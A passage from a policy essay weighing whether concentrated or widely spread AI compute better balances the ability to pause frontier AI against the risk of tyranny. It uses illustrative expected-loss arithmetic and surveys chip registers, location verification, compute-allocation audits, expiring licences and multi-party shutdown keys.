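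In the inequality, q is the same whether compute is concentrated or spread, but a strong enforcement body could raise q for concentrated compute alone. Suppose such a body raises the chance of a successful pause from 0.7 to 0.8 but also raises the chance of attempted abuse from 0.2 to 0.3. The expected loss from concentration becomes 6 + 15 = 21, the same as from spreading, so concentration loses its advantage.

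Spreading chips doesn't avoid this problem if a government may later have to gather them again. If it succeeded, it would put nearly all the chips under one authority, probably during an emergency and with less time to agree on safeguards. Both courses therefore carry some of the danger of concentrated power, and s is lower than it seems whenever a pause is likely.

Companies strong enough to refuse to share their chips might also be strong enough to refuse a pause, so c may be low in the same cases where o is low. With o at 0.2 and c at 0.6, spreading is better by 7 instead of 4. But a pause that works could reduce q, because it would stop anyone from building the much more capable AI that a small group would need to replace soldiers and officials. This is the best reason to think a pausing authority might lower the overall risk of tyranny, but it holds only if the authority restrains its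 own members as firmly as everyone else.

### The worry about an indefinite pause

Even a successful pause could do lasting harm if nobody ended it. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause probably couldn't achieve its supporters' goals, and that if it could, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny" too much. It refers readers to the researcher Matthew Barnett for the second point. He is not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*.

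Matthew Barnett thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date. Governments might do this openly, or they might keep extending a pause that was meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its nuclear plants, which became part of a permanent move away from nuclear power. A safety standard might also be so strict that no developer could ever meet it. If developers had to prove that a system wasn't hiding its intentions, Barnett thought they probably couldn't do so for decades.

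He also argued that a pause would need more and more force to maintain. Any country that broke it could become immensely rich, so maintaining it for long would probably take something like a world government. As chips and algorithms improved, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers. He thought it might eventually take only about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train human-level AI, an amount of compute that cost around $1 million at the time. The draft treaty sets its limit at the same amount. If he was right, the treaty would eventually need a lower limit, and inspectors would have to find clusters much smaller than the ones that are already hard to find.

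One answer is that countries would give up a pause before they accepted a global police state. That makes tyranny less likely, but a long pause would then probably fail, which lowers c. Matthew Barnett recognised that his argument could be read as a warning about the harm a long pause would do or as a reason to doubt that anyone could maintain one.

Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumer machines would be wrong even if it were possible, so they would address the problem of ever smaller computers more directly, by restricting research. *The Closing Window* also proposes this. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research. But those people would lose a good deal of freedom, and the restrictions might have to last as long as the pause.

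How much we would lose from a long pause also depends on what it forbids. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on the subject, reports that the participants couldn't agree on what "pause" meant. There was some agreement that a successful pause would ban only frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4. People could still build smaller models, either freely or with approval from an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Such a pause would give up much less than a ban on all AI development, but it would still delay any cures and wealth that more advanced systems might bring.

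The inequality can account for a pause that never ends. If a successful pause has a chance e of lasting too long and causing a loss D, each successful pause saves L − eD on average instead of L. The left side becomes p(c − r)(L − eD). With e at 0.2 and D at 50, it falls from 9 to 8.1, and concentration is still slightly better. With e at 0.5, it falls to 6.75, and spreading is better by 0.25. The formula counts only pauses that the world needs, but concentrated compute would make unnecessary ones just as easy to impose.

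Supporters of a pause can reduce e by saying in advance what would end it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until a research field has a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They also suggest waiting for strong controls on misuse, a cautious development project under global monitoring, and wide agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect that all this could take decades.

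These conditions are better than none, but each leaves a lot to judgement, and the governments making that judgement might prefer to keep the powers the pause had given them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could also face pressure to end the pause. If they suspected that a secret project was close to building superintelligence, they would have to decide whether to maintain the pause or build superintelligence themselves. Under the draft treaty, that decision could rest with as few as two governments, which would also know where most of the world's chips were.

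## Arrangements meant to keep both choices open

A government that can't tell which danger is greater may want an arrangement that guards against both. It would have to let authorities stop the chips and leave no holder able to shut everyone else out. Most proposals do well on one requirement and poorly on the other, and the few that might meet both are the least developed.

### Renting widely while the chips stay in few places

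Barnett recommends the most mature compromise, in which small buyers rent chips housed by a few companies instead of buying their own. A university could then run its experiments in a large data centre that inspectors already know about. This needs no new technology, since OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their chips. Most chips are still in American data centres, but Barnett wants governments to act soon because the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

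Rented compute is as easy to pause as any other concentrated compute. But renting does little to reduce the owner's power to refuse access, since the owner can end a rental or attach conditions. The owner's government can interfere too. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it was applying new US rules on remote access to chips worldwide, and a bill before Congress would further restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. A country that rents all its compute abroad therefore depends on a foreign company and on that company's government.

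A law could strengthen the renters' position by requiring large providers to serve any lawful customer at published prices, and customers who were turned away could then sue. But the providers would still run the machines, and AT&T's treatment of its rivals showed that a company required to give access can make that access very unattractive.

### Registers and chips that report their location

Another approach is to have several independent owners and a record of every chip. Ownership already looks a little like this, because the five hyperscalers compete with one another. But all five are American, and outsiders can only estimate their holdings.

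A register is easier to start than to keep accurate, because owners move and resell their chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body, whose records would amount to a register, could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

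Chips that report their location would let that body check its records. In the method CSET prefers, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shanghai, provided it comes from that chip. A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network delay could explain it, and someone may have to check in person.

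CSET compared this method with video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. It concluded that timed messages backed by physical inspections would work best, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the system has significant shortcomings that policymakers have neglected.

Some companies already use similar tools. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. It covered more than 100,000 chips at the end of November 2026, which would be about 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 if each chip were an H100. Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in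 renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

The industry is more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing.

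The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the requirements, points to working prototypes on H100s. Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale, which would be hard to get without the deployment they oppose. CSET suggests that regulators first let companies choose a method, then decide after a testing period whether to make any compulsory.

Location reports would save inspectors a lot of searching, but they show only where a chip is, and a chip in its registered building could still be training a forbidden model. The reports also don't require anyone to share chips, though a government that can find chips again has less reason to keep them from new owners.

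### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, three bills on chips were close to becoming law as part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed them for the first time. His was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

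The Chip Security Act deals with the location of chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This could be location software, but it could also be periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners can move chips before the auditors arrive unless inspections are random or come at very short notice. A delay of up to a year also matters because the stock of chips is growing fast.

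Both the act and Nvidia's new requirement apply only outside the United States. They would make chips that have spread abroad easier to find, which weakens premise 3. But they leave out the American data centres that house most of the world's AI chips, so they do not strengthen premise 4.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules. Both fit Barnett's advice to prevent the spread of chips and the means of making them.

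US chip curbs may also make it harder to agree on an international register. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections in July. China would have little reason to trust location records that an American agency kept to enforce a ban against it.

### Audited disclosure of how companies divide their compute

Even a perfect register wouldn't show authorities what the chips were doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Larsen and Dean published it on 18 November through the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A.

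A company would first log all its jobs, including details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours of use. AI systems and staff would then separate the jobs that help make models more capable from those that don't, and convert the hours on different chips to a common unit. The company would then publish the totals. When a developer rents its chips, an auditor could presumably compare the log with the cloud provider's records.

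In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Other research, such as safety work, gets 4%, filters against misuse get another 4%, and 7% is idle. To slow down, the company would move compute out of capabilities research. In a second example, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%, 2.7 times its earlier share.

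A slowdown of this kind would widen access instead of leaving chips idle. But customers would still be renting the compute, and the company would probably earn more from them. Disclosure would show outsiders how much compute a company could share, but it wouldn't give them any right to use it.

Larsen and Dean's plan would also fall well short of a full pause. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. They think a year is most likely too little, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. If OpenAI had observed the limit at the end of 2025, it would still have had about 260,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities work. At a third of their rated speed, these could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a week.

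Companies and auditors could also disagree about how to classify a job, because some safety research makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any job with such an effect as capabilities work, but they acknowledge many edge cases and aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

### Licences that expire

Unlike registers and disclosures, an expiring licence would let authorities stop a chip whose owner won't cooperate. The chip would hold a digital permit valid for, say, 90 days, and would stop working unless a licensing body issued a new one. The body could impose a pause just by not renewing permits, without knowing where each chip was.

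In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, requires tracking but, as Newsroom America and Faisal describe it, not licences. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip.

An expiring licence would be crude by itself, because it would stop chatbots as well as training runs. To stop only forbidden training, the licensing body would have to know what the chips had been doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways to find out. Chips could keep traces of their own activity, network devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and power meters could help show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done. Operators might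 be able to add the network devices and meters to existing chips. The body could then renew licences only for sites whose records showed no forbidden training.

Much of this technology is unbuilt or has had little testing. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes its proposed system as a design that has not yet reached laboratory tests. Determined owners could probably get round today's mechanisms, and Barnett wants governments to fund research until the mechanisms can withstand attacks by states.

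Licences would also not cover chips already sold without them. If every chip made from January 2027 needed a licence and compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, unlicensed chips would make up about 16% of total compute after two years and 6% after three. But they would still amount to up to 50 million H100-equivalents, and authorities would need a register to track them.

Expiring licences could also help against a holder who refuses to share. The licensing body could refuse to renew a hyperscaler's licences unless the company reserved a tenth of its capacity for others or sold some of its chips. The company could go to court, but delay would no longer favour it if its chips stopped working in the meantime. The threat would be weaker if hospitals and ministries depended on those chips, because a government might not dare to let the chips stop working.

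### Who controls the recall mechanism

The main objection to recallable chips is that they shift power to whoever controls the recall mechanism. A university that owned licensed chips could use them only as long as the licensing body allowed. Critics of concentration want people to have compute that the most powerful holders can't switch off, but a pause requires someone to be able to switch it off. An arrangement can meet both needs only if the people who control the licences are not the ones independent compute is meant to restrain.

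One reply is to divide control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with tools that both check compliance and enforce it, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Suppose five bodies each hold a key and decide independently. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a justified shutdown and a 20% chance of supporting an abusive one.

| Approval needed for a shutdown | Chance that a justified one goes ahead | Chance that an abusive one goes ahead |
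|---|---|---|
| The only key-holder | 80% | 20% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 67% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
| All 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring three approvals out of five works better than relying on a single key-holder in both cases. The improvement depends on the five bodies deciding independently. If one president appointed all five and they always voted together, the chances would go back to 80% and 20%.

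Chips with a shutdown control keep running if too few key-holders agree to stop them, while chips with expiring licences stop if too few agree to renew the licences. If a renewal needs all five signatures, any one body can stop the chips by withholding its own, so the chance of an abusive shutdown is 67%. If it needs three, the chips stop only if at least three bodies refuse.

The AI Overwatch Act would create a limited form of shared consent by giving Congress 30 days to block licences for some sales of advanced chips. But it covers only the sale of chips, not their later use. It would also reassure few foreign owners, because Congress and the Commerce Department belong to the same government.

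Another way to limit the licensing body's power is to renew licences automatically unless a site exceeds a published limit. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, which governments would enforce through law and through chip security features like those in modern phones. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. The same essay calls for public and non-profit AI development and for spreading AI's benefits widely instead of concentrating power in a few hands. Caps could also work with many independent owners, because authorities can limit the size of a computation without deciding which owners to trust.

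A fixed cap soon goes out of date because algorithms improve, so somebody has to lower it. Whoever can do that could also set it so low that small owners' chips become useless, or exempt allies. An automatic rule therefore makes abuse less frequent but doesn't remove the opportunity for it. The rule would protect owners better if several independent key-holders had to approve every change.

### Ten owners, one owner or ten thousand

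To see how much chip registration and renewable licences could achieve, suppose there are 1 million H100-equivalents and a government learns that it needs a pause within six months. The chips could belong to one company, to ten independent owners with 100,000 each, or to 10,000 owners with 100 each. Only the ten owners have registered their chips, and their licences last 14 days.

The ten owners are easy to find, and inspectors could visit them all within days. If one of them defied the pause, it would need about 17 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a third of the chips' rated speed, and its 14-day licences would run out before then. With 90-day licences, it could perform five times that many operations. Short licences make a pause more secure, but they also give the licensing body more chances to interfere. If all ten owners defied the pause together, they could reach 10<sup>26</sup>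 operations in under two days, so even 14-day licences would be too long and the government would have to cut the power.

A single owner is as easy to find, but has enough chips to reach the limit alone in under two days. The 10,000 owners are much harder to deal with. Nobody registered their chips, so inspectors would first have to find them. Even if inspectors knew every address, they would need almost five years to visit all the owners at 40 a week, and after six months 896,000 chips would still be unmonitored. The remaining owners could pool those chips and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under two weeks, even if training across so many sites took six times as much compute.

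| | One owner, no licences | Ten owners, registered chips with 14-day licences | Ten thousand unregistered owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach every owner | Days | Days | Almost five years, plus the search |
| What one defiant owner could do | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under two days | Less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before its licences expire | Very little alone |
| Who could shut an outsider out | The owner | All ten together, or the licensing body | Almost nobody |
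| Who could switch off all the chips | The owner | The licensing body | Nobody |

The single owner does worst on sharing. If it is 80% likely to refuse a request, an outsider has a 20% chance of getting compute. With ten owners who are each just as likely to refuse but decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 11%. That chance could rise back to 80% if they agree to refuse or answer to the same government. Ten thousand owners could hardly shut anyone out, but someone who needed 50,000 chips would have to make at least 500 deals.

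Ten equal owners might not stay equal. If one owner's stock of compute tripled every year while the others' doubled, its share would grow from 10% to 27% in three years and 46% in five. The licensing body could prevent this by refusing licences to any owner above a certain share. This power is another reason it matters who runs the body.

The case for the ten-owner arrangement depends on r, the chance of a successful pause after compute has spread. In the earlier comparison, which used invented values, r was 0.4, and the expected loss was 19 if compute stayed concentrated and 21 if it spread. If registration and licences raise r to 0.6, the expected loss from spreading falls to 15, which makes ten owners better than one by 4.

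That result assumes that s, the chance that others prevent an abuse of power when compute has spread, is still 0.8. If one government could switch off all ten owners' chips at will, s might fall to 0.5, the same as the chance of preventing abuse when compute is concentrated. The loss would then rise to 21, which is 2 more than with a single owner. Ten owners are better only if s is above 0.6, which probably depends more on whether anyone can control the licences alone than on the exact number of owners.
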